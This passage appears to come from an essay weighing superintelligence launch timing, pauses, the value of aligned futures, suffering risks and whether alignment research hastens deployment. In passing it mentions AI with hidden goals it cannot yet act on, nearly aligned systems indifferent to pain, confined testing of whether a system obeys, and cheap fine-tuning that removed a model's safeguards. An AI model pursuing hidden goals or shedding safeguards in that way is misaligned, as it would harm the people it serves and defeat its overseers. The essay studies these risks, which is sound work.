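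With alignment solved and a remaining risk of 6%, people who expect 1,400 years of life after a successful launch should launch at once if the risk is falling by 10% a year. If they waited 18 years, which was best for humanity's survival, 36% of them would die before the launch. They would accept a short delay if it reduced the risk enough. For example, if emergency diplomacy could halve the risk in a year, the best wait would be about ten months.

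### Whose interests count

This ethical choice can change the best launch date by about fifty years, even between people who agree about the risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. On those assumptions, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about fifty years. Someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today should launch immediately, because waiting a year raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a relative gain of 2%, while 2.5% of people die.

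Häggström finds the restriction to existing people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority. He also objects that Bostrom measures only how long and how well people live, when many people want other things too. Häggström, for example, cares about future generations, and the calculation leaves that preference out. He suspects that the average person would think it mad to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, although he has no survey to support this.

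Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he considers the person-affecting view at most one part of a more complicated ethics, and that he wanted to find out what it implies. That is legitimate to investigate, but anyone who takes a launch date from his tables also accepts the assumption that extinction is bad only because of the people it kills.

It is hard to say how many people accept that assumption. In the discussion of the paper, one reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked directly, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Another reader argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Both claims are plausible. People seem to care about humanity's survival without thinking about it much, and they may never have had to weigh it against their own lives.

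Governments' priorities are equally unclear. They plan to store nuclear waste safely for centuries, but Bostrom points out that they spend far more on benefits for the present population and leave large debts to the next generation.

Another objection in the same discussion was that, by this reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. That is a little unfair, since an alchemist's elixir had no realistic chance of working. But if each generation that did get a realistic chance were entitled to take it at a 19% risk of extinction, humanity would probably not last many generations. Each generation would also be deciding without considering the interests of the people who would have come later.

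The conflict would mostly disappear if people could wait without dying. One reader suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics would justify a later launch, and he thinks existing preservation methods may already be good enough, although hardly anyone uses them. He adds that if people became safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach.

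### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety work may be much more productive at some times than at others. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into a first phase, which lasts until a system is ready, and a second phase, in which its developers deliberately hold it back. In the first phase, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over to the real one, while in the second they can test the real system in confinement and use it to help with the research.

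In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. Pausing for the first sixteen months after the system exists would remove almost half of the risk, whereas the five years of research beforehand would remove less than a quarter. If the risk would have been 20% at the start of the first phase, the best pause is about nine months.

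If people could also shorten the first phase, the best plan in this scenario would be to reach the second phase immediately and then pause for sixteen months. They would launch almost four years sooner than by default. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and then release it carefully.

He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is and can keep testing it. In this model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time. A few tests will usually expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Deciding in advance how to respond to the results is better than fixing a launch date. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing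 lets developers launch about two years sooner, at a slightly higher risk.

This advice is less convincing when alignment is already solved. Developers can study a system for months to learn whether it obeys them, but outsiders still won't know what orders the developers intend to give. Dr Reeves would have welcomed a long period in which only he had a superintelligence. A late pause could still be valuable if an aligned system were used during it to design ways to verify treaties or to search other systems for secret loyalties, and if outsiders could see what its owners asked it to do.

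The world may also be unusually dangerous at that point, if systems just short of general intelligence spread bioweapons or raise tensions enough to start a major war. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around then, they are more likely to rise than fall. In his five-year scenario, if the yearly risk of death doubles when the system becomes available, the best pause shortens from nine months to less than four.

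### When the risk comes every year

In all these models, the launch is a single gamble. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), instead considers AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones asks how long a planner maximising total well-being should run it, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

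Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises incomes by 10% a year, that the gains last after people switch it off, and that each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six years' income today. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as a permanent 10% rise in income is worth more than 1% of everything people have, including their lives. This is true when a year of life is worth less than ten years' income.

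If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should stop after 40 years, when the accumulated risk has reached about 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. The reason, as in Aschenbrenner's model of growth and safety, is that extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich.

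Jones also finds that people should tolerate a much larger accumulated risk if AI lowers ordinary death rates. That makes sense, because someone who already has plenty can still want another decade of life. So, as in Bostrom's results, the case for taking a serious risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

Solving alignment would lower the yearly risk but might not remove it, since people could still misuse the AI each year. If the risk fell from 1% to 0.1%, the four and a half years in the example would become about 27. But whoever controlled a superintelligence might not agree to switch it off at the end of that period.

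### How a pause can go wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that people can simply choose the launch date. In practice, they would have to persuade companies and governments to stop, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways the attempt could backfire.

One difficulty with a pause is timing. A pause that comes years before anyone can build a dangerous system may achieve little, and people who thought it pointless will be harder to persuade when a pause matters. Campaigners may lose credibility if companies ignore their warnings and no disaster follows. Government rules may also create a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer.

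Research can also continue out of sight. Developers may move to a less scrupulous country, or a government may exempt its own military. The only people with access to advanced AI would then be soldiers and officials working in secret, which would make a coup easier. Some countries may cheat on a treaty, and an accusation of cheating could itself start a conflict.

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers could afford 32 times as much after ten years. They could then make a sudden leap without having learned from intermediate systems. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that cheap hardware would let many more groups build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. In the worst case, anyone could build one on a personal computer. Solving alignment makes a sudden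 leap less worrying, but it doesn't limit the number of owners, which is Herd's concern.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and he acknowledges that a campaign for a pause might do some good even if it failed, for instance by attracting money for safety research. His list is therefore a better argument for designing a pause carefully than for refusing to pause. Stopping chip production as well as AI training, for example, would reduce the sudden leap but would need stricter enforcement.

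He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates the current lead at only a few months. He thinks that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

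### How a pause could become permanent

Repeated postponement is one way a delay could become a permanent ban. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always finds a reason to wait another minute. When the launch date arrives, the risk is immediate and the benefits still seem far off, so people postpone the launch, and they may do the same on the next date.

Endless postponement could happen even if everyone were perfectly consistent. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, so waiting thirty years suits them. Thirty years later they are old and want to launch, but healthy, middle-aged successors have replaced them. Rivalry between developers would normally prevent this, but a single dominant government or a strict global authority would not face that pressure.

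The possibility that a pause never ends matters most when the launch is already fairly safe. With a remaining risk of 6%, the 18-year wait described above raises the chance of a good outcome by only about 3 percentage points. If a permanent pause is as bad as a catastrophe, a chance of just over 3% that the pause never ends would cancel that benefit. With a remaining risk of 20%, it would take a chance of about 17% to cancel the benefit. Someone who expects a good future without superintelligence could accept higher chances.

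An agreement could reduce this danger by expiring on a fixed date unless governments voted to renew it. They might always renew it, but they would at least have to give their reasons each time.

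## How good the future with an aligned superintelligence would be

If a pause never ended, humanity would lose whatever a superintelligence could have added to the future. Earlier examples used assumed figures for this gain, such as a future an eighth better than the alternative. Some people who work on alignment think the future could be hundreds of times better. Others expect even a safe and wealthy civilisation to fail to achieve most of what it could, or fear that it would spread suffering on an enormous scale.

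### Soares's estimates

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book calling for a global ban, argued in 2022 that giving up superintelligence forever would be a terrible mistake. He sorted possible futures by how good they would be:

- In a strong utopia, people realise at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- A weak utopia falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with flourishing human civilisations.
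- A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people today.
- Worse futures range from middling ones, which are no worse than an empty universe, to dystopias, which are.

He then guessed how likely these were in different situations:

| Who shapes the future | Soares's estimate |
|---|---|
| People with an aligned superintelligence | Near certainty of a strong utopia |
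| A misaligned superintelligence | 90% chance of a universe with little conscious experience, 10% chance of one that is good on balance |
| People who never build one | 80% chance that aliens or their AI eventually overpower humanity; otherwise, about an 82% chance of at least a weak utopia |

Soares stresses that these numbers are off the cuff. The near certainty in the first row follows mostly from his definition of alignment, which requires people to have solved every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. One reader pointed out that requiring alignment with idealised values seems to make the good outcome true by definition. Another imagined many people owning aligned systems and using them unwisely, and roughly halved the chance of a good future. For intent alignment, the second reader's worry is more relevant.

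The 80% figure for aliens rests on an argument about when intelligent species appear. If intelligent life arises easily, ambitious civilisations will eventually occupy most of space, and no new intelligent species can appear on planets they have already taken. Any intelligent species that does appear should therefore appear early in the universe's history, as humans seem to have done. Soares treats this as modest evidence that aliens exist, probably more than 100 million light-years away. A reader objected that humanity would have plenty of time to reach the limits of technology without superintelligence. The reply was that human minds, which can hold only a few things in memory at once, would still lose to minds that could direct millions of machines.

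Even if that is right, it is only a reason to build a superintelligence eventually. A delay of a few centuries would hardly matter to an encounter so far in the future, and a defender of Soares's argument accepted this.

Leaving aliens aside, Soares expects people to do fairly well without superintelligence, but orders of magnitude worse than they could with it. These claims are compatible because a weak utopia can realise anything from a tiny fraction of the potential value to almost 95% of it. If the future without superintelligence were worth a hundredth as much as the future with it, building it would be better unless the remaining transition risk exceeded about 99%. But most people would consider a universe full of flourishing human civilisations wonderful, and they may doubt that anything could be a hundred times better.

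### A narrow target

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) also says that the best futures could be vastly better than merely wonderful ones. But he doubts that people would reach them just by avoiding catastrophe and becoming rich.

He puts humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century above 80%, but expects the future that follows to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). Raising the surviving future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

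A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who values a happy, peaceful world at 10% must think that a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than that world for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitive, and add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on other people's behalf.

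They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they please, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. This future could still fall far short of the best one, and its inhabitants might never notice. It might be tiny compared with what people could have built, since a galaxy of flourishing lives might be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system. Or its laws might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

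Past societies give some support to this worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and many of them, including some of the victims, saw nothing wrong. Today, religious conservatives also condemn the modern world for widespread loss of faith, socialists for extreme inequality, and environmentalists for mass extinction.

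MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 100% on four factors and 3% on the fifth would then score only 3% overall. In their toy model, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, while one in the top 0.1% is worth about 0.48, roughly fifteen times as much.

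But the result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were averaged instead, a future with one very low score would still be worth about 81%. Multiplying seems right for some combinations, since freedom doesn't matter in a universe with nobody in it. It seems wrong for others, since free and happy people who are all rather alike still have much of what makes their lives worth living.

The size of the reachable universe also means that few futures would achieve most of the possible value. Humanity could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. An upper limit on value could avoid this conclusion. If one happy solar system achieved half the maximum, a civilisation spread over 10²² stars would achieve nearly all of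 it. But if the limit applies to good and bad things separately, and the two count equally, then using one star's worth of resources to produce misery would cancel half the total, even if everything else went well.

Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit is more forgiving. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough happiness elsewhere, would count as mostly great as soon as somebody added a single happy solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that hard to believe. One could also conclude that no single number can represent how good a whole future is. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside views on which some futures can't be compared at all, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption.

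A future with superintelligence could fall far short of the ideal and still be better than one without it, where people would face most of the same moral questions with less help in answering them. If the future with superintelligence were worth 10% of the best feasible one and the future without it 1%, building it would be ten times better. The shortfall is a stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to refuse it. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting fifty years would reduce the future's expected value by about 5%, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the quality of the eventual future from 10% to just over 10.5%. But waiting would help only if people used the time to become wiser about what to aim for.

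### Whether people would agree on what to aim for

People often hit narrow targets when they try. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), another essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers design them to fly. If future people agreed about what was good and wanted to bring it about, a superintelligence could help them do it.

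Today's agreement about how to improve people's lives may not last. Philosophers disagree about whether a life goes well because of pleasant experiences, getting what one wants, or things such as friendship and knowledge. This rarely affects how anyone should help a poor family, since money and medicine help on every theory. But a civilisation that could design new minds would have to choose between the theories. It could fill a planet with beings who felt constant bliss but had no friends and learned nothing. That would be the best possible use of the planet if only pleasant experiences matter, but it would waste nearly all of it if a good life requires friendship and knowledge.

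Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would settle such disputes. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them too strange to care about. If there aren't, people who begin with different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones. A defender of Soares's position is much more optimistic, predicting that on full reflection he would want the same things as humanity as a whole. This is partly because space contains so many resources that satisfying everyone's selfish wishes would use very little of them. That is a good reason to expect generosity, but generous people can still disagree about whether to fill a distant galaxy with new minds or leave it untouched.

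People with different values could also trade. Somebody who mainly wants Earth to remain natural could give up her claim to distant galaxies in return for control over Earth's forests, and somebody who wants as many happy minds as possible would gladly accept. Both would get most of what they wanted without agreeing about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a combination of partial agreement and trade is more plausible than universal agreement. But the ability to bargain also makes threats possible. If one group cares intensely about suffering, another could threaten to create suffering minds unless it got a larger share. Such threats could wipe out the gains from trade or leave everyone worse off.

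An intent-aligned superintelligence could make people better informed about all of this. It could explain to its owner the strongest case against his views and tell him what he would probably believe after another century of thought. But this would only help if he asked and cared about the answer.

### Lock-in of values

People have usually been able to correct moral mistakes because no generation could bind all later ones. Rulers died, and their successors repealed their laws. A superintelligence could run indefinitely and enforce the same constitution the whole time. If slaveholders in 1700 had owned an obedient one, they could have told it to preserve slavery forever. A system that followed the values most people held at the time might also have preserved many of their prejudices.

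Settling space could also make early choices permanent. The first settlers might claim almost every resource that humanity will ever be able to reach, and might easily defend their claims against later arrivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could begin within years or decades if AI made industry grow explosively. Giving resources to whoever arrived first would favour the most aggressive. Giving everyone an equal share would be fairer, but some people would waste theirs or use it to cause harm. Another of their papers, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warns that governments could have to make decisions of this size far faster than they are used to.

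Keeping every decision open isn't enough, because a society that never settled anything might drift towards values that nobody today would recognise as good. MacAskill therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, people with different moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions thoughtfully. He doesn't want to choose the final destination now. Soares similarly hopes that human values will mature, and suggests that an aligned superintelligence might put up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to people.

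Temporary rules could help. For example, governments could agree to share the solar system's resources for thirty years and then renegotiate. But a country that did well out of the first agreement might be strong enough to refuse new terms. *Alignment to Evil* warns that authoritarians could capture even a project set up to solve alignment, in which case they would have no reason to let anyone revisit their decisions.

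Refusing to build a superintelligence doesn't avoid lock-in either. Soares thinks a world that never built one would probably have fallen under a permanent dictatorship opposed to new technology. That may be too pessimistic if advanced chips remain easy to monitor. But a permanent ban would need a permanent enforcer, which could abuse its power.

### Animals, digital minds and suffering

Some people think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. They worry particularly about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding sees "massive moral urgency" in worst-case risks. From this perspective, an aligned superintelligence could be dangerous because it would let people do much more of what they already do.

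People already keep tens of billions of farmed animals in misery every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the improvement in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Even a 50% chance that animals aren't conscious would only halve the expected suffering. If the hundred billion people in a common-sense utopia farmed animals at today's rate per person, there would be about twelve times as many farmed animals as now. People who loved nature might also stock other planets with wildlife, and many of those animals would starve or be eaten alive.

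An intent-aligned superintelligence wouldn't object to any of this unless its operators did. But it could also make animal farming unnecessary, because almost nobody buys meat in order to make an animal suffer. If it invented animal-free meat that tasted the same and cost less, most animal farms would close even if shoppers never thought about ethics. This is probably the strongest reply to the worry about farming, but it doesn't apply to wild animals, because nobody is paid to cause their suffering or would save money by ending it.

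Digital minds could eventually far outnumber biological ones. A company might start a million copies of a worker in the morning, set each one a task and delete them all in the evening. If the copies had feelings, the law might still treat them as ordinary software that their owner could use as it liked. Giving the copies full rights might cause a different problem. If each one could vote, whoever made copies fastest could win any election, and humans might lose control of their societies.

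Soares believes that machines can be people, but that a system can also be extremely capable without experiencing anything. If he is right, engineers could build digital workers that could not suffer. A superintelligence might be able to determine which designs were conscious. But its owners would have a financial interest in hearing that none were. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that developers might train AI advisers in ways that favoured convenient answers.

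#### When nearly aligned is worse than misaligned

A misaligned superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to fill the universe with minds, and Soares expects most misaligned systems to leave it largely without conscious experience. A system that was almost aligned with human values would care about minds and create a great many of them, so a small error in its values could matter enormously. It might, for example, keep people alive indefinitely but attach no importance to whether they were in pain. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering could reasonably prefer the paperclip-making system to this one.

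This objection applies mainly to partly solved alignment. A system that pursues what is good for people in general will not overlook their pain. But even a perfectly obedient system could produce the same result if its owner wanted revenge on his enemies or wanted sinners to suffer forever.

#### How much weight suffering should get

How serious these dangers are depends partly on how bad suffering is compared with how good happiness is. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, and a share f of a civilisation's resources produces suffering while the rest produces happiness, the civilisation is good on balance when

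(1 − f) − w × f > 0

f < 1 ÷ (1 + w)

MacAskill himself estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight, which puts the limit between 20% and about 9%. If suffering counted a thousand times as much, the limit would be about 0.1%. A participant in a discussion of Soares's estimates would refuse an even chance of the best and worst possible futures, but might accept a 90% chance of the best and a 10% chance of the worst. Those choices make sense if the worst future is more bad than the best one is good, but no more than nine times as much, which is close to MacAskill's range.

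MacAskill also expects people to create terrible things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. He therefore suspects that improving good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, although he is far from certain. He adds that s-risks are so hard to reduce that many people working on the problem have concluded they are "clueless" about what would help. His source is a notice of a leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that researches s-risks. This difficulty is a reason to doubt particular projects to reduce s-risks, but it doesn't make the risks any smaller.

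It is also unclear whether people would cause less suffering without a superintelligence. They would still farm animals, and some narrower AI systems might be conscious. People might also eventually settle other planets without knowing which of their machines could feel.

### The same two futures on four moral views

The following comparison holds the facts fixed and changes only the ethics. All the figures are illustrative.

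In the future without a superintelligence, ten billion people live on Earth with the same quality of life as people today, and they have an average of 40 years left each. Animal farming continues at its present scale. The background risk of this future ending is 0.1% a year, so it lasts a thousand years on average.

With an aligned superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that everyone dies at launch. Otherwise, the risk of extinction disappears, people alive today live another 1,400 years, and life becomes 50% better. After a thousand years, humanity settles a million planets with ten billion people on each, and these settlements last a million years. Each planet has a thousandth of the animal suffering that Earth has now.

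A "world-year" below is one year in which ten billion people live as well as they do today.

| What counts | With superintelligence | Without it | Better choice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 1,680 years of life at today's quality | 40 years | Build | Nobody lives longer, and life gets less than 25% better |
| Total human welfare | 1.2 trillion world-years | 1,000 world-years | Build | Without superintelligence, people have more than an 80% chance of settling the planets just as well |
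| Suffering only | 800 million years' worth of Earth's present animal suffering | 1,000 years' worth | Don't build | People never leave Earth, and they end animal farming quickly |
| Total human welfare, discounted by 3% a year | 40 world-years | 32 world-years | Build | Life gets less than 21% better |

On the total view, the choice depends on which option gives people the better chance of settling the million planets. The 20% risk of extinction would matter much only if people could settle those planets without a superintelligence. If they had a 90% chance of doing so, launching at a 20% risk would be a mistake. Counting animal suffering would not strengthen the case against building, because each planet-year without superintelligence contains a thousand times as much of it as a planet-year with superintelligence.

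In the row for suffering, happiness counts for nothing, which is an extreme position. On this view, even the chance that everyone dies at launch is an advantage, because dead people don't suffer. People can give suffering priority without accepting that, for example if they think killing is wrong whatever its consequences, or if they give suffering extra weight without ignoring happiness. Suppose a year of Earth's present animal suffering is as large as a world-year of human happiness. If suffering gets ten times the weight of happiness, building is much better, because the future without superintelligence is worse than nothing. Not building becomes better only when suffering counts about 1,500 times as much as happiness.

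At a discount rate of 3% a year, the million planets count for almost nothing, because anything a thousand years away is worth about one ten-trillionth of the same thing now. The choice then depends on how much life on Earth improves in the next few decades. If the remaining transition risk is 6% instead of 20%, an improvement of 3% would be enough to favor building superintelligence. At 1% a year, however, the distant planets are worth about 5,400 world-years, compared with about 90 for the entire future without superintelligence.

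A person who discounts the future at 3% a year would also accept strange bargains, such as making every year from 2250 onwards half as good in exchange for one extra world-year today. If she controlled a superintelligence, she might use up resources that later generations would need, which would be a disaster on the total view.

A deal could resolve some of these disagreements. People who want to maximise total welfare could promise to keep animal farming off the new planets and to protect digital minds. They would give up very little, since almost all the value they care about comes from the people living there. Those who count only suffering would gain a lot, but they might still refuse. In this example, they would prefer building superintelligence only if each planet contained less than one part in 800 million of Earth's present animal suffering, and nobody could promise that with much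 confidence.

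## What this means for the value of alignment work

People who disagree about whether anyone should build a superintelligence can still agree that alignment research is worth doing. Someone who opposes building one may still support the research, because a misaligned superintelligence would be worse than an aligned one. But if a superintelligence will be approved only after alignment researchers have signed off on it, their work also helps bring it about. Opponents then have to ask whether an aligned superintelligence would be better than none.

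The value of alignment research depends on how much better an aligned superintelligence would be than a misaligned one, and on whether the research makes it more likely that somebody builds superintelligence at all. If somebody will build it whatever alignment researchers do, only the difference between aligned and misaligned matters, and the research is valuable even if the world would be better off without superintelligence. If the research makes building it more likely, the value of the research also depends on how a world with superintelligence compares with a world without it.

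### What a better chance of alignment is worth

Let A, M and N stand for the value of a future with an aligned superintelligence, with a misaligned one, and with none. A already allows for the remaining transition risk, and N for background risk. Let b be the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, and q the chance that it is aligned if they do. Building then has an expected value of

E = q × A + (1 − q) × M

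and the future as a whole has an expected value of

b × E + (1 − b) × N

Raising q turns some misaligned futures into aligned ones, which adds b × (A − M) for each unit. Raising b swaps a future worth N for one worth E, so it costs N − E for each unit. If every point added to q also raises b by c points, the research does more good than harm when

b × (A − M) > c × (N − E)

Suppose N is 1, A is 0.8 and M is 0, as they might be for someone who expects life to be equally good with or without superintelligence but puts the remaining transition risk at 20%. She would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, even if it were aligned. If q is 50% and b is 90%, then E is 0.4, each point of q adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 points of value, and each point of b subtracts 0.6. Alignment research then has a net benefit unless each extra point of q raises b by more than 0.72 ÷ 0.6 = 1.2 points.

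If b is only 30%, each point of q is worth 0.24, because most likely nobody builds a superintelligence and the research goes unused. The limit then falls to 0.4 points.

The table gives the limit for other values of A, with N, M and q as before.

| Value of a future with an aligned superintelligence (A) | Limit if b is 30% | Limit if b is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
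| 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | None | None |

If A is 2, a coin flip between an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence is worth as much as having none, so raising b doesn't lower the expected value. If A is 1.2, an aligned superintelligence is still better than none, but building one is worth the risk only when q is above 83%. Below that threshold, even a supporter of superintelligence has some reason to worry about research that speeds up its development.

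These limits hold for small changes but can fail for larger ones, because b can't rise above 100%. In the main example, where b starts at 90%, raising q by more than 7.5 points does good even if it makes building certain. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly inevitable therefore has little reason to worry that alignment research will do harm by making it more likely.

Suppose that b starts at 30%, and that researchers solve alignment completely, raising q from 50% to 100%. This encourages companies and governments to build superintelligence, and b rises to 90%. The expected value was 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.82 before the breakthrough, and afterwards it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 0.82. The expected value doesn't change because the breakthrough made superintelligence both safer and much more likely. If A were 1.2, the same breakthrough would raise the expected value from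 0.88 to 1.18.

All of this assumes that A is greater than M. People who prioritize preventing suffering may reject this assumption for a system that is only nearly aligned. On their view, partial progress on alignment could do harm even if it made no one more likely to build advanced AI.

### Why the research might make building likelier

Nielsen argues that alignment work makes superintelligence far easier to develop commercially. Nobody will pay for an assistant that ignores instructions, so companies hire people to make it obey. A more obedient assistant sells better, and the income pays for a more capable model. He calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety". Stopping dangerous technologies from spreading also improves safety, but nobody makes money from it, so he thinks far too few people do it.

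Nielsen also doubts that alignment removes much of the danger, which he thinks comes from the power superintelligence gives people. An aligned model may refuse to help a terrorist, but he cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Armies and people who value unrestricted access to the truth may never want a model that refuses. They can also build an unsafe model with the methods used to make a safe one, which saves them part of the cost.

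Nielsen's argument therefore raises c, because alignment makes AI easier to sell, and lowers A, because even a world of obedient superintelligences would be very dangerous. If A were 0.2, the limit would be 0.2 points even with a 90% chance of building.

Nielsen is surely right that companies profit from some alignment research. But the market rewards only the kinds of alignment that customers notice. A company loses business if its AI deletes a client's files, but not if its AI has a hidden goal that it can't yet act on. Research into hidden goals does less to sell products, so it probably does less to raise b, and it is also less likely to happen without outside money. A could be as low as 0.2 only if there were cheap, catastrophic weapons left to discover. Nielsen suspects there are, but he acknowledges that neither he nor his opponents can prove it.

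Wei Dai makes a related distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy an AI without solving them. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has little value and may do harm, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the other problems.

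Suppose the legible problems will take eight years to solve and the illegible ones ten, and companies will launch a superintelligence as soon as they have solved the legible ones. They will launch two years too early. If more researchers join and solve the legible problems in four years, the launch will come six years too early. But if somebody convinces the companies that the illegible problems are real, they will wait ten years. This is why Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He adds that a project can turn from useful to harmful once leaders understand the problem it addresses, and that the people working on it should then move to another project.

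Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers working on alignment, yet he felt bad when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to do that work. He says he arrived at the argument above while trying to work out why. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists some of the problems he has in mind, including that AI may need to be good at philosophy before it can safely help with alignment research, and that AI systems that coordinate unusually well may concentrate wealth and power. Many of these problems would remain even if every system obeyed its operator.

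People may also take more risk when safety improves, which is known as risk compensation. The government in the timing example above would launch at a transition risk of 9%, which is too high for humanity as a whole. Suppose the risk is 12%, so the government waits. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 8%. The government launches, and everyone faces an 8% risk that they would otherwise have avoided for the time being. If a treaty or a better technique was on its way, publishing this one made the world less safe. A technique that cut the risk to 0.5% would not have caused this harm, since no one would have gained much by waiting.

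At the extreme, the government launches as soon as the risk falls to 9%, whatever caused the fall. Alignment research then makes the launch earlier but no safer. If the risk falls by 10% a year, a technique that cuts it by a fifth brings the launch forward by just over two years. That would help people alive today but hardly improve humanity's long-term chances.

### Replies

Some readers distrusted Dai's argument because of its form. One summarised it as the claim that people shouldn't make things better because others will respond by doing something bad, and said the standard reply is "good things are good". Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since everyone would like an AI that is both safe and capable. The reader replied that capabilities research builds a dangerous thing directly, whereas safety research does harm only if someone else then makes a bad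 decision.

Dai has the stronger argument about the slogan, because predictable reactions are consequences too. A doctor who knows that a patient will celebrate good test results by driving home drunk has a reason to think about when to deliver them. But the reader's suspicion is also reasonable, because the benefits of a safety technique are often fairly direct, while any estimate of the harm depends on a guess about what executives and governments will do.

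That guess may be wrong. Another reader called it "the halt assumption" and doubted that leaders would hold back even when a problem was obvious. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Dai's objection weakens the more willing leaders are to deploy systems with unsolved legible problems, because solving those problems then does less to bring the launch forward. If leaders would deploy regardless, c in the formula is close to zero, and work on legible problems is worth doing after all.

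A reader also replied that many of the philosophical problems could wait. If the first superintelligence lets people correct it, they can study ethics afterwards with its help. Dai asked who would do the correcting, which brings back the dangers of intent alignment. The reader agreed that this was a disadvantage but thought the problem might be easier to solve than Dai supposes.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, has given the most detailed defence of practical alignment work. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, whose success in 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI. If any alignment research has made superintelligence more likely, RLHF is an obvious candidate.

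In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano concludes that the work on RLHF did more good than harm. He guesses that his part in RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He says that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, so ChatGPT would have impressed people without RLHF. He also thinks someone else would probably have developed the method.

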